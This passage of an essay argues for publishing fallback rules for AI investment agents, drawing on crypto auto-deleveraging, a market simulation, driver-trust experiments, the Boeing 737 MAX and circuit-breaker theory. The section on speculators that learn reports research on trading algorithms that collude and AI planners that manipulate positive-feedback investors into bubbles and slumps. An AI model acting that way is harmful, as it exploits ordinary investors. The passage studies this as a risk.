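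The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders, but brokers can still carry them out by watching the price themselves and sending a market order when it reaches the stop. NYSE Arca, a sister exchange that had never accepted stop orders, saw an even larger surge in market orders that morning.

The evidence against stop orders is incomplete. The SEC's first analysis did not identify where the extra market orders came from. According to Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*, members of the SEC's advisory committee generally blamed stop orders without a limit price. Paul O'Donnell, a managing director at Morgan Stanley, suggested that the SEC use non-public trading records to trace the orders. The exchange also had a reason to look for causes outside its own procedures, since many of the shares listed there had opened late.

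### 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices plunged after Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and a fallback that protected the exchange surprised traders. Many traders held perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price, never expire and allow very large bets with borrowed money. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how an exchange deals with traders who lose more than they have.

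1. A trader puts up $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a coin will rise. If the price falls 9%, the trader has lost $900, and the exchange closes the bet while there is still $100 left.
2. If the price falls too fast, the exchange may be able to close the bet only after a 12% fall. The loss is then $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader put up.
3. The exchange covers such shortfalls from an insurance fund. When many traders fail at once, the fund may run out.
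4. The exchange then closes the bets of traders on the winning side, which caps what it owes them. This is called auto-deleveraging.

Most exchanges choose whose bets to close first by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage, the size of the bet relative to their own money. A trader with a 50% profit and a leverage of 10 scores 5, so the exchange closes their bet before that of a trader with an 80% profit and a leverage of 2, who scores 1.6. Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures is on exchanges that use this kind of ranking.

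Users could read about auto-deleveraging beforehand. *Auto-deleveraging*, a help page from Hyperliquid, one of the largest of the newer exchanges, gives the ranking formula and the price at which positions close. Hyperliquid also promises there that users with no open positions will never bear others' losses. On 10 October, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes.

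Many traders were angry, even though the exchange had published the rule. Some had protected coins they owned by betting that the price would fall, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that exchanges reduced or closed some of the best-hedged of these bets. Suppose a trader owns $10,000 of a coin and has bet the same amount on its fall, so that gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet and the coin then falls 20%, the trader loses $2,000. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a note by the law firm Seward & Kissel, adds that stop orders may not help in such a crash either, because there may be no buyers.

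The published formula determined traders' order in the queue, but they could not know how far down it the exchange would go, because that depended on other people's losses. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid closed more than it needed to, and that the excess cost profitable traders between $45.0 million and $51.7 million in profits. The figure depends on Chitra's own benchmark for what was necessary. An outsider could make this calculation only because, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out, Hyperliquid publishes its rules and runs them on a system whose records anyone can read.

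### A simulation of AI wealth managers

AI agents could put rules like these into many more accounts. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that such agents already manage real money for ordinary investors, and that the Bank of England has warned they could trigger a market meltdown. In October 2026, independent researcher Kohli published a simulation of what might happen if AI agents managed a sizeable part of the stock market.

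The simulated market has 20 shares, and its investors include a few thousand clients, each with their own agent. Every trading day goes as follows.

1. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well. One part of the view is common to all AI models, another is specific to the company that provides the agent's model, and a third is specific to the client. Agents also expect recent price trends to continue.
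2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent updates its target portfolio. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves.
3. Every agent runs a risk check. Half of them apply a volatility target, and 30% apply a drawdown cut, which halves the holding after a 15% loss and restores it once the loss has shrunk to 7.5%.
4. The agents trade at once, and their combined orders move prices. The effect grows with the size of the orders, but less than proportionally, and it fades over the following weeks.

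Kohli based the simulation on real data where possible. The share prices come from 8,312 days of returns for 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The model providers' market shares match worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Kohli took the similarity between different providers' models from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), in which language models traded in a simulated market and more capable models behaved more alike. Nobody knows how much of the market AI agents will manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%.

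The main measure is the fall in share prices that the agents cause over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The falls barely showed in ordinary statistics such as the market's yearly volatility, which the agents raised only from 19.5% to 19.7% even when they managed 15% of the market.

Kohli then compared the agents with traditional robo-advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-advisers', depending on how much of the market the agents managed. These ratios are rough because each is an average of three runs. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

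#### Replaying the 2020 crash

Kohli also replayed real crashes with the agents added. In the COVID-19 crash of 2020, the 20 shares fell 39.7% from peak to trough. With agents managing 10% of the market, the shares fell a further 8.6 percentage points. The agents made the 1998 and 2011 crashes worse by 2.5 and 1.8 points, but made the 2008 crash 1.5 points shallower. In that slower decline, they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices hit bottom.

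The 2020 figures give an idea of how a drawdown cut would have affected a hypothetical client with $60 in those shares and $40 in cash. The client's agent sells half the shares when the portfolio is down 15% and buys them back when the loss has shrunk to 7.5%. At the low point, the client would have had about $81, compared with $76 for someone who did nothing. But by the time the shares had regained their old price, the client would have had only $92.50, while the person who did nothing would have had $100. Only then would the agent have bought back in. A robo-adviser that kept the portfolio at 60% in shares by buying during the fall would have ended above $100, before costs. This example shows why a client might reasonably refuse the protection.

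#### Which fixes worked

Kohli tested several ways to make the agents less dangerous when they managed 5% of the market. The last column gives the change in clients' yearly returns after adjusting for risk and trading costs.

| Fix | Change in tail losses | Change for clients, percentage points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten model providers of equal size | 0% | +0.03 |
| Views tailored more to each client | +6% | +0.41 |
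| Random noise added to each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Risk rules varied between agents | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% | 0.00 |
| Spreading, varying and capping together | −63% | +0.36 |

At model providers' current market shares, the agents' views were only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. But these views mostly led agents to sell one stock and buy another, which hardly affects the market as a whole. The whole market falls when agents move from stocks into cash together, which the risk rules made them do in the simulation.

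Using several providers also reduced the harm from false news. When Kohli fed false bad news to the largest provider's model, which served about 80% of the agents, the market fell by about 1.05%. When ten providers had equal shares and one received false news, the market fell by 0.19%.

The best fix depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the rules reduced tail losses by 65%, and spreading trades reduced them by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown cut, spreading trades reduced losses by 34%, but varying the rules made no clear difference, partly because clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite fix for each rule, so a firm should test its own rules before choosing one.

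#### How far to trust the simulation

A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions. It is a fair way to compare fixes because Kohli ran each one with the same clients, views and underlying share prices, which is impossible in a real market. The combined fix reduced tail losses by 59% to 70% under 14 different sets of assumptions. The gain for clients was not consistent across those sets, so it is safer to say that the fix cost them nothing measurable.

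The size of the losses is much less certain. The simulated agents are simple formulas, not language models. Other investors are represented only by the effect of trades on prices, so none can buy at low prices during a fall or sell ahead of the agents. The replay of 2020 probably counts some selling twice, because real prices that year already reflected sales by funds with volatility targets. Kohli cites an estimate that up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management.

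The finding about model providers also depends on how Kohli built the agents. The agents' views could only adjust a portfolio modestly, and separate rules decided when to cut risk. If a language model made that decision, agents with the same model might well sell at the same moment. Ross and colleagues found that when their agents shared information that turned out to be misleading, the market became less stable than with traders who knew nothing. Their market had only one asset, so agents could not switch between shares. A firm that lets its agent judge when to cut risk should therefore not assume that the choice of model is harmless.

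### Telling users about varied rules

Cutting risk after a 15% drawdown may be sensible for one client and easy to explain, but it becomes a problem when many firms declare the same threshold. If a thousand similar portfolios all use 15%, a thousand agents sell at the same moment. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 20%, about a hundred sell for each further percentage point of loss, and buyers have time to respond.

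A firm can vary the thresholds and still declare them precisely. It could pick a number at random for each client and tell them, say, 13%, which the client can check as easily as a standard 15%. But if the market recovers after a loss of 14%, this client will have sold near the bottom, while another with a threshold of 16% will have sold nothing. The firm would have to explain beforehand that the difference was due to chance and that varying the thresholds protects both clients. Volatility targets are harder to explain, because Kohli also varied how quickly old price moves lose weight in each agent's estimate of risk, and few users would know what to do with that number.

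Staged selling is easy to describe: "We will sell a fifth of the amount on each of five days." But the client needs to understand that the later sales may fetch less. If prices fall 2% a day, the $12 sale in the first example brings in about $11.50. Someone who trades with borrowed money may not have five days, because the lender can force a sale sooner.

A cap on total trading is the hardest to declare, because whether a client's sale goes through can depend on what other people's agents are doing. In Kohli's version, once the agents' combined trades pass 20% of normal daily volume, they can trade no more than 10% of that volume that day. A firm could at least tell clients how often to expect the cap to take effect. It did so on 14.6% of days when Kohli used it alone, but on 0.7% when agents also varied their rules and spread their trades.

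The cap also requires rival firms to pool their trading figures, which they would be reluctant to show each other. Kohli proposes that they combine encrypted totals with a little random noise, so that nobody can see a single firm's or client's trades. In a test that represented ten million clients, the cap worked as well with the noisy total as with the exact one. Without such an arrangement, a firm can vary its own clients' thresholds but cannot know how many agents elsewhere will be selling at the same time.

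## What users gain from knowing beforehand

A firm could build a good fallback without telling users about it, so telling them is worth doing only if it leaves them better off. This is the third of the five premises. Knowing the fallback beforehand could help users decide whether to consent, choose an agent, prepare, and rely on the agent correctly when conditions change.

Knowing an agent's fallback policy beforehand lets clients consent to its risks. No experiment is needed to show this, because a client can't accept the risk of halts of up to a day without knowing about them. Disclosure can also help users choose between agents. Someone who may need to sell at short notice can avoid an agent that halts, but only if firms describe their fallbacks in comparable terms and at least one of them offers something different. Few users would make the comparison themselves, but a financial adviser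 or reviewer could do it for thousands of them.

Users can prepare by keeping a second account, a spare route or some cash. Suppose a client loses $80 a year in returns by keeping $2,000 in the bank instead of in shares, and would pay $500 in fees if the agent halted just when the rent was due. The reserve is worth keeping if the chance of such a halt in a given year is above 16%. The client cannot judge this chance without knowing how often the agent halts and for how long.

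Knowing the policy beforehand helps users rely on the agent correctly on the day conditions change. A client who wrongly thinks the agent is selling will do nothing, and one who wrongly thinks it has stopped may sell as well and end up with fewer shares than they wanted. Most of the experiments concern this benefit, and they involve cars, robots and games.

### Experiments with cars and robots

Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, deals with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. In one experiment, 51 people each read one of three descriptions of such a system: one covered all its possible failures, one left them out, and one was wrong. With experience, people who had read the wrong or incomplete description gradually corrected their understanding. Leaving out the failures raised trust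 at first, but trust then fell steadily as people ran into unexpected limits.

A firm that leaves bad news out of its declaration may win customers early and disappoint them later. Drivers meet the limits of cruise control often enough to learn them, but an investor may see how an agent responds to a market crash only once in ten years. Experience is therefore a much poorer substitute for a declaration in the investor's case.

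In *The More You Know* (2019), Kraus and three colleagues at Ulm University tested the effect of warning people about malfunctions in advance. Their 47 participants played a game on a tablet in a driving simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through and went into a "safe mode", slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. Everyone knew that a safe mode existed. Some participants also learned what could cause a malfunction (reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck), heard in detail what the car would do, and experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The table gives average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the people whose car malfunctioned.

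| What they knew | After practice | Just before the malfunction | Just after | One measurement later | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safe mode exists (11 people) | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Explanation and rehearsal (12 people) | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust dipped in the first group, which had received something like a one-line declaration, but hardly changed in the second. The fuller warning also did not clearly lower trust before the main drive. Across all 47 participants, that trust averaged 5.19 with the warning and 5.33 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

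With groups this small, a drop in trust may be real even if it isn't statistically significant, and both groups ended at the same level of trust anyway. It is also unclear whether the explanation or the rehearsal helped. A hint comes from an earlier experiment by the same team, in which all 31 participants rehearsed a malfunction without any explanation. Among those who then met one in the main drive, trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites older studies in which knowing a system's limits beforehand reduced the loss of trust after errors.

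The simulated car stopped by itself, so the experiment could not show whether forewarned people act better. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a study with 26 participants, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' reactions to a failure of the system depended on how they understood it, not on how much they trusted it. If the same holds for investors, a firm that wants to know whether its declaration works should ask clients what the agent will do rather than how much they trust it.

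A warning may also improve people's opinion of an agent without making them want to use it again. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, showed 317 people online a story about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks a robot for a can of Coke. In most versions, the robot brings Sprite. In half of those, it first warns that Coke might be hard to tell from other sodas. On scales from 1 to 5, the warning raised ratings of the robot's competence from 3.03 to 3.27 and trust in it from 2.73 to 3.01. But it barely changed participants' estimates of how willing Chris would be to use the service again (2.97 with the warning, 2.94 without). Their estimate was 4.61 when the robot made no mistake.

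The robot's response after the mistake mattered more. Willingness to return was 2.66 when it offered no remedy, 3.06 when it apologised, and 3.12 when it offered options such as going back to look again. Participants were reacting to an imaginary wrong drink, and people who lose savings may react differently. Still, the traders who lost positions to auto-deleveraging in October 2025 were angry even though the exchange had published the rule.

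### When an update changes what users have learned

Users come to rely on an agent's habits, and an update can change them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with an online game. Paid workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. If they accepted its answer, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead use a perfect method that earned nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, and accept its answers on the rest.

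Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. If Marvin now made mistakes on objects it used to get right, workers did worse than those who had kept the less accurate version.

Over 100 objects, a worker who knew exactly when the old version was wrong would accept its 80 correct answers and earn 4 cents for each, or $3.20. If the new version's 15 errors all fell among those 80 objects and the worker kept accepting its answers for them, the worker would gain 4 cents on each of 65 answers and lose 16 cents on each of the other 15, for a total of 20 cents.

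Updates like this can easily happen by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second models were more accurate overall, but they made mistakes on between 24% and 60% of the cases the first models had got right. Penalizing new errors during training reduced the problem, at first with little loss of accuracy.

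The workers came to rely on Marvin's habits through experience, but a declared fallback creates the same kind of reliance. Suppose an agent used to sell after a 10% loss, and an update raises the threshold to 15%. The new rule may be better on average and still hurt a client who arranged a loan around the old one. A firm should therefore announce the change, and explain what is different, before it takes effect.

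### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest case for telling users in advance comes from aviation. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It took over part of the flying in rare conditions, though it was not strictly a fallback, and most pilots did not know it existed.

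On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, its chief technical pilot asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. He argued in an email that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The FAA agreed. The staff could not establish whether the pilot knew of the redesign. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down, because it wanted pilots to be able to switch to the new aircraft without simulator training.

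In October 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the crew had a harder time responding properly because Boeing hadn't disclosed MCAS, according to AirlineRatings, and that the crew had managed the emergency poorly, according to The Phnom Penh Post. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* says that this crew took about eight, as did another crew with the same problem the evening before. The earlier flight landed safely, so a crew could survive the problem without knowing about MCAS.

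The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 with 157 people on board, is harder to interpret. By then, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had sent instructions that listed nine possible signs of trouble and referred pilots to an existing procedure, without naming MCAS. The FAA later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told Congress that the instructions left pilots with a poor understanding of how MCAS worked, that the listed signs did not single out an MCAS failure, and that the FAA should have required training.

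Boeing then described MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, therefore called it misleading for the Ethiopian report to blame a lack of documentation. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB thought the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, and that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions but no formal training. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, US and French investigators both suggested that the airline had not trained its pilots properly in the recommended response.

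Some of the danger did not depend on what pilots knew. MCAS relied on a single sensor, it kept reactivating, and the faulty readings set off a burst of other alarms at the same time. In a simulator, investigators found that the controls became too heavy to move after MCAS had activated twice without the pilot countering it. In 2012, after a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", a Boeing engineer asked whether knowledge and training would make pilots fast enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow. For an AI agent, it is safer to assume that some users will be too slow, however well the firm has informed them.

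### Three objections

The most familiar objection is that nobody reads disclosures. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. Disclosures tend to be too long and complicated, and people meet so many that shortening any one hardly helps. Boeing's dealings with airlines support this argument. In 2014, Boeing described MCAS to Southwest Airlines on two slides of a 75-page presentation, and the information never reached the airline's pilots. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing used a seven-word parenthesis in a bulletin to reveal that a standard warning worked only on aircraft with an optional extra, which less than 20% of them had.

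This objection is strong against long documents but weaker against other ways of telling people. A few expert readers are enough to help users choose between agents, because advisers and journalists can pass on what those readers find. But to prepare for a fallback or rely on the agent correctly, each user has to know the rule personally. Firms should therefore save users' attention for the few agents that can do them serious harm, and not brief them on agents that only do things like book restaurants.

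A declaration may also make people feel safer than they are. Suppose a client knows that the agent will sell after a 15% loss, and so feels able to hold $80 of every $100 in shares instead of $60. In a slow decline, the agent sells in time. But if prices fall 30% before it can sell, the client loses $24 instead of $18, even though the declaration was accurate. This risk makes Kraus and colleagues' result less reassuring, because people whose trust survives a malfunction may be well informed or complacent, and researchers cannot tell which from a trust questionnaire. A firm can reduce the danger by putting an example of failure, in dollars, next to the promise.

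The third worry is that a declaration serves mainly to shift blame onto the user. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing and the FAA overemphasised the pilots' part in the Lion Air crash. A firm could defend itself in a similar way if its client had signed a declaration. Whom a declaration binds depends on its wording. Betterment's clause about limited access in volatile markets excused the firm and promised clients nothing, but clients could hold a firm to a commitment such as "We will not keep the agent halted for more than one trading day".

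### Four ways of telling users

A firm can put its fallback in the terms of service, show a warning when the user sets up the agent, run a rehearsal, or let the user choose the fallback.

| Method | What the user has to do | Helps most with | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause in the terms | Find it and read it | Choice, through advisers and reviewers | Most users never see it |
| Warning at set-up | Read a few lines | Consent | Easy to forget within months |
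| Rehearsal | Go through a simulated crash | Correct reliance | Takes time and covers only some cases |
| Choice of fallback | Compare options and pick one | Consent and preparation | Many users may keep the default |

The ratings in the table are partly inferred, because the car experiments compared a short statement with a fuller explanation and a rehearsal but did not test a clause or a choice.

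A rehearsal for an investment agent could take three minutes. The app would replay a day from March 2020 using the client's own portfolio, show when the agent stops, send the message the client would receive, and ask what they think is happening to their shares. The firm could learn from a wrong answer that the client has misunderstood, which it can't learn from a ticked box.

Letting users choose a fallback makes them think about what they could bear to lose. It may also spread out the selling in a crash, as Kohli's varied risk rules did, unless most people keep the default. But it gives the firm another excuse if the fallback fails, because the client picked it. A firm should therefore offer only fallbacks it is willing to defend as suitable for that client. For an account with borrowed money, a choice at set-up and a yearly rehearsal seem reasonable. For ordinary savings, a short warning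 and a yearly reminder may be enough.

### A sample declaration

A declaration for an agent that manages a brokerage account could read as follows.

- Trigger: The agent stops normal trading if the S&P 500 falls 5% below the previous day's close, or if no new prices reach it for 60 seconds while the market is open.
- Action: It cancels any orders that have not gone through and places no new ones. The only exception is that if your loan exceeds 40% of the value of your shares, it sells shares until the loan is down to 30%.
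- What you are left with: You keep your shares and cash, minus anything sold to repay the loan. Your shares can go on losing value.
- Notice: We text you and your second contact within five minutes.
- Restart: After a gap in prices, the agent restarts once prices have arrived without a break for 30 minutes. After a 5% fall, it restarts only when you approve.
- Exceptions: The agent cannot sell while the exchange has paused trading, and it cannot take back a trade that has already gone through.

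Suppose the index is down 4% at 10:00 when the firm's price feed fails. The agent stops a minute later. At 10:30 the index reaches 7% down, which triggers the first market-wide halt, and it closes down 12%, just short of triggering the second. The agent receives prices again the next morning.

For a client with no loan and $10,000 in shares that follow the index, the outcome matches the declaration. The shares lose $1,200, about $800 of it after the agent has stopped. If the outage also blocks the firm's text messages, this client can still work out from the news that the agent must have stopped, because the index is more than 5% down. With an undeclared fallback, the client would have to wait for a message. But the declaration does not explain how to sell without the agent. It should give the number of a trading desk that has its own source of prices.

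The same client would be worse off with a $3,800 loan. Once the index has fallen just over 5%, the loan passes 40% of the shares' value and the agent should sell, but it has no prices to trade on. By the close, the loan is 43% of the value, and bringing it back to 30% would take a sale of about $1,660. The lender may force a sale before the agent can make one. The list of exceptions should therefore include missing prices. Better still, the firm could limit loans to 32% of the shares' value at the start of each day, so that even a 20% fall, at which the exchanges close for the day, would only bring the loan to 40%.

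The restart rule fails too. The next morning, after half an hour of steady prices, the agent restarts without asking, because it had stopped over missing prices and never detected the 5% fall that should have required the client's approval. The rule needs another sentence: "When prices return, the agent checks whether the index fell 5% in the meantime and, if it did, waits for you to approve the restart."

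## How others react to a published fallback

If a firm tells a million clients how its agent will behave, everyone else will find out too. Rival traders, other drivers and the clients themselves may act on this information before the fallback starts. The fourth premise holds only if their reactions don't undo the benefit. Publicity makes a sell-off worse in some economic models and milder in others, and there is some evidence for both.

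### The magnet effect

If traders know that the market will close at a certain price, some will hurry to trade before it gets there. Their hurry can speed up the fall towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how this could happen when traders bring their trades forward:

1. An investor has to sell a block of shares today and would get the best price by spreading the sales over the afternoon.
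2. The index falls to 5% below the previous close. With a halt due at 7%, waiting has become risky.
3. The investor sells everything at once, at a worse price.
4. Others do the same. Their selling pushes the index closer to 7%, so waiting becomes riskier still for anyone who has not yet sold.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which nobody has to sell by a deadline. The pressure comes from investors who have borrowed money. A simplified version, with invented numbers, goes like this:

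1. Shares closed at $100 yesterday. Optimists think a share is worth $102 and pessimists think $96. The optimists borrow to buy more, so the price is nearer their figure than the pessimists'.
2. In a falling market, an investor with a loan can stay solvent by selling a little at a time. During a halt nobody can sell, so the optimists want to repay their loans before it begins.
3. Without loans, the optimists cannot afford all the shares. The pessimists have to take the rest, and they will pay only what they think a share is worth. At the moment of the halt, the market price is therefore the pessimists' price.
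4. The halt starts at $93. Bad news worth $3 a share is enough to bring the pessimists' figure down from $96 to $93. Without the breaker, the same news would have left the price at $97.

In this example, $3 of bad news causes a $7 fall. The example exaggerates the effect, but the direction is the same as in the full model. As the price nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and the halt becomes more likely. In Chen, Petukhov and Wang's 2017 draft of the paper, the breaker also tended to lower the share price. In the published version, breakers can still leave investors better off if much of the trading they prevent is misguided speculation.

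Both models assume that people fear being locked in. A trading halt on an exchange locks everyone in, but when an agent halts, clients may still be able to sell by phone or through another app. If they can, they have little reason to rush when the index is down 4% and the agent is due to stop at 5%. If the firm freezes the whole account, as Betterment in effect did, they have good reason to sell before the halt. A firm that declares a halt should therefore keep another way to sell open and mention it in the declaration.

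*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, found that a trading halt triggered by a set level of volatility had milder side effects than one triggered by a price. But volatility is harder for a user to check than a fall in an index.

Investors may also race to sell when there is no circuit breaker, because each fears that the others will get out first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this to a bank run and describes the circuit breaker as regulators' standard tool against it. A published halt can therefore stop this race, but it can also start another as investors try to sell before trading stops.

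### Trading against a forced seller

If an agent's published rule is to sell, other traders can exploit it at the user's expense. In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen modelled what happens when traders know that someone else will have to sell. These traders sell at the same time, which drives the price down further, and then buy back at the lower price. The forced seller gets less money, and a trader can even profit by causing the crisis that forces the sale.

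Suppose a share trades at $92, and its price falls by $1 for every 10,000 shares sold and rises by $1 for every 10,000 bought. A group of agents will sell a total of 50,000 shares if the price touches $90.

1. A speculator borrows 20,000 shares and sells them. The price falls from $92 to $90, and the speculator gets $91 a share on average.
2. The agents' rule takes effect. They sell 50,000 shares, and the price falls from $90 to $85.
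3. The speculator buys back 20,000 shares as the price rises from $85 to $87, paying $86 on average.

The speculator makes $5 a share, or $100,000, without knowing anything about the company. The agents' users sold at an average of $87.50, although nothing had happened to the business.

The plan fails if bargain hunters bring the price back to $92 before the agents sell. The speculator then has to buy back at an average of $93 and loses $40,000. An attack is therefore worth trying only if the chance of setting off the rule is above 40,000 / 140,000, or about 29%. When the firm has published the $90 threshold, the chance may be close to 100%. If outsiders know only that the threshold is between $82 and $92, with every price equally likely, a push to $90 has one chance in five of working and loses at least $12,000 on average. To be sure of reaching the threshold, the speculator would have to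 sell 100,000 shares, which would give bargain hunters much more time to arrive.

#### Speculators that learn

AI may help speculators find such sellers and act together. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, describes two ways trading algorithms can end up colluding. Some learn strategies that respond to price moves. Others drop aggressive strategies too early because of a learning bias that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Either way, the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information.

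Newer work by Goldstein and colleagues at the Wharton School deals with algorithms that plan ahead. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market where a few well-informed speculators trade alongside "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The market also has arbitrageurs, who would normally correct the price but have limited means. The speculators learn to trade aggressively in the same direction, creating a bubble or an artificial slump, and then to unwind their positions together at a profit. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation of the positive-feedback investors.

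An agent with a drawdown cut is a positive-feedback investor, since it sells after a fall and buys back after a recovery. The Wharton result comes from a model, so it shows that such manipulation could be profitable, but not how common it is. It still weakens the case for secrecy, because a speculator that learns from prices may discover where selling tends to start even if no firm has published a threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) recommends that central banks use simpler, more robust rules and less deliberate ambiguity, because AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict the agents. If the same holds for investment firms, they should choose a fallback that still works when rivals know it.

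### When publicity helps

The outsiders described so far used what they knew to get ahead of the seller, but outsiders can also use it to decide that the shares are worth buying. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), Gérard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, tried to explain how a modest amount of automatic selling could have contributed to a crash as large as the one in 1987. Most investors know little about a company beyond its share price. When the price drops, they cannot tell whether someone has bad news or a computer is following a rule. If they suspect bad news, they hold back or sell, and the price drops further.

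Announcing a sale in advance can reduce the price drop it causes. Suppose investors see someone sell shares worth 1% of the market. Half of such sales come from people who have learned that shares are worth 3.6% less, and half come from portfolio insurers who have no special information. Investors who cannot tell the difference will mark prices down by 1.8% (half of 3.6%), plus, say, 0.2% for taking on extra risk, for a total of 2%. If the insurers announce their sales beforehand and everyone believes them, only the 0.2% discount remains.

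The gain is larger when falling prices lead to more selling. With a price impact of 2%, Kohli's formula turned a 1% fall into one of about 3.6% when insured portfolios made up 30% of the market. With an impact of 0.2%, the feedback drops from 0.72 to 0.072, and the total fall is

1% / (1 − 0.072) ≈ 1.08%

These numbers are only an illustration, but Gennotte and Leland's model supports the same conclusion. They compared hedging that everyone knows about, hedging that only a few market professionals know about and hedging that nobody recognises. Prices moved least in the first case and most in the last, where a small piece of bad news could cause a sudden crash.

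Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer studied announced trades in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991). Traders who announce their orders in advance usually pay less to trade, because the announcement signals that they have no private information and gives buyers time to gather. Other traders may gain or lose. Once the sellers without private information have identified themselves, the market may treat the remaining sellers with more suspicion. If one firm declares its agents' selling rule and another doesn't, the second firm's clients may therefore get worse prices.

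An announcement helps only if people believe it, and someone with bad news would also like to claim that a computer made the decision. That claim is hard to fake when the firm declared the fallback months earlier, with a trigger anyone can check, because the firm could not have known the news when it wrote the rule.

Some evidence from the oil market suggests that others don't always exploit a plan published in advance. The United States Oil Fund, an exchange-traded fund, has to replace its expiring futures contracts every month and publishes the dates. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, looked for signs that other traders exploited this schedule. They found that spreads were narrower on the replacement days and more traders were offering to take the other side.

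Those trades took place on a schedule, though, while a fallback takes effect in a crisis, when potential buyers may be short of money themselves. The reaction also depends on who knows about the rule. In October 1987, professionals guessed that portfolio insurers had a backlog of sales and sold ahead of them, while most investors had no idea why prices were falling. It may be worst if only professionals know, since some traders can then get ahead of the sale and the rest aren't reassured. Such partial knowledge is also the most likely result when a firm tries to hide a rule that affects thousands of accounts.

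### China's four-day circuit breaker

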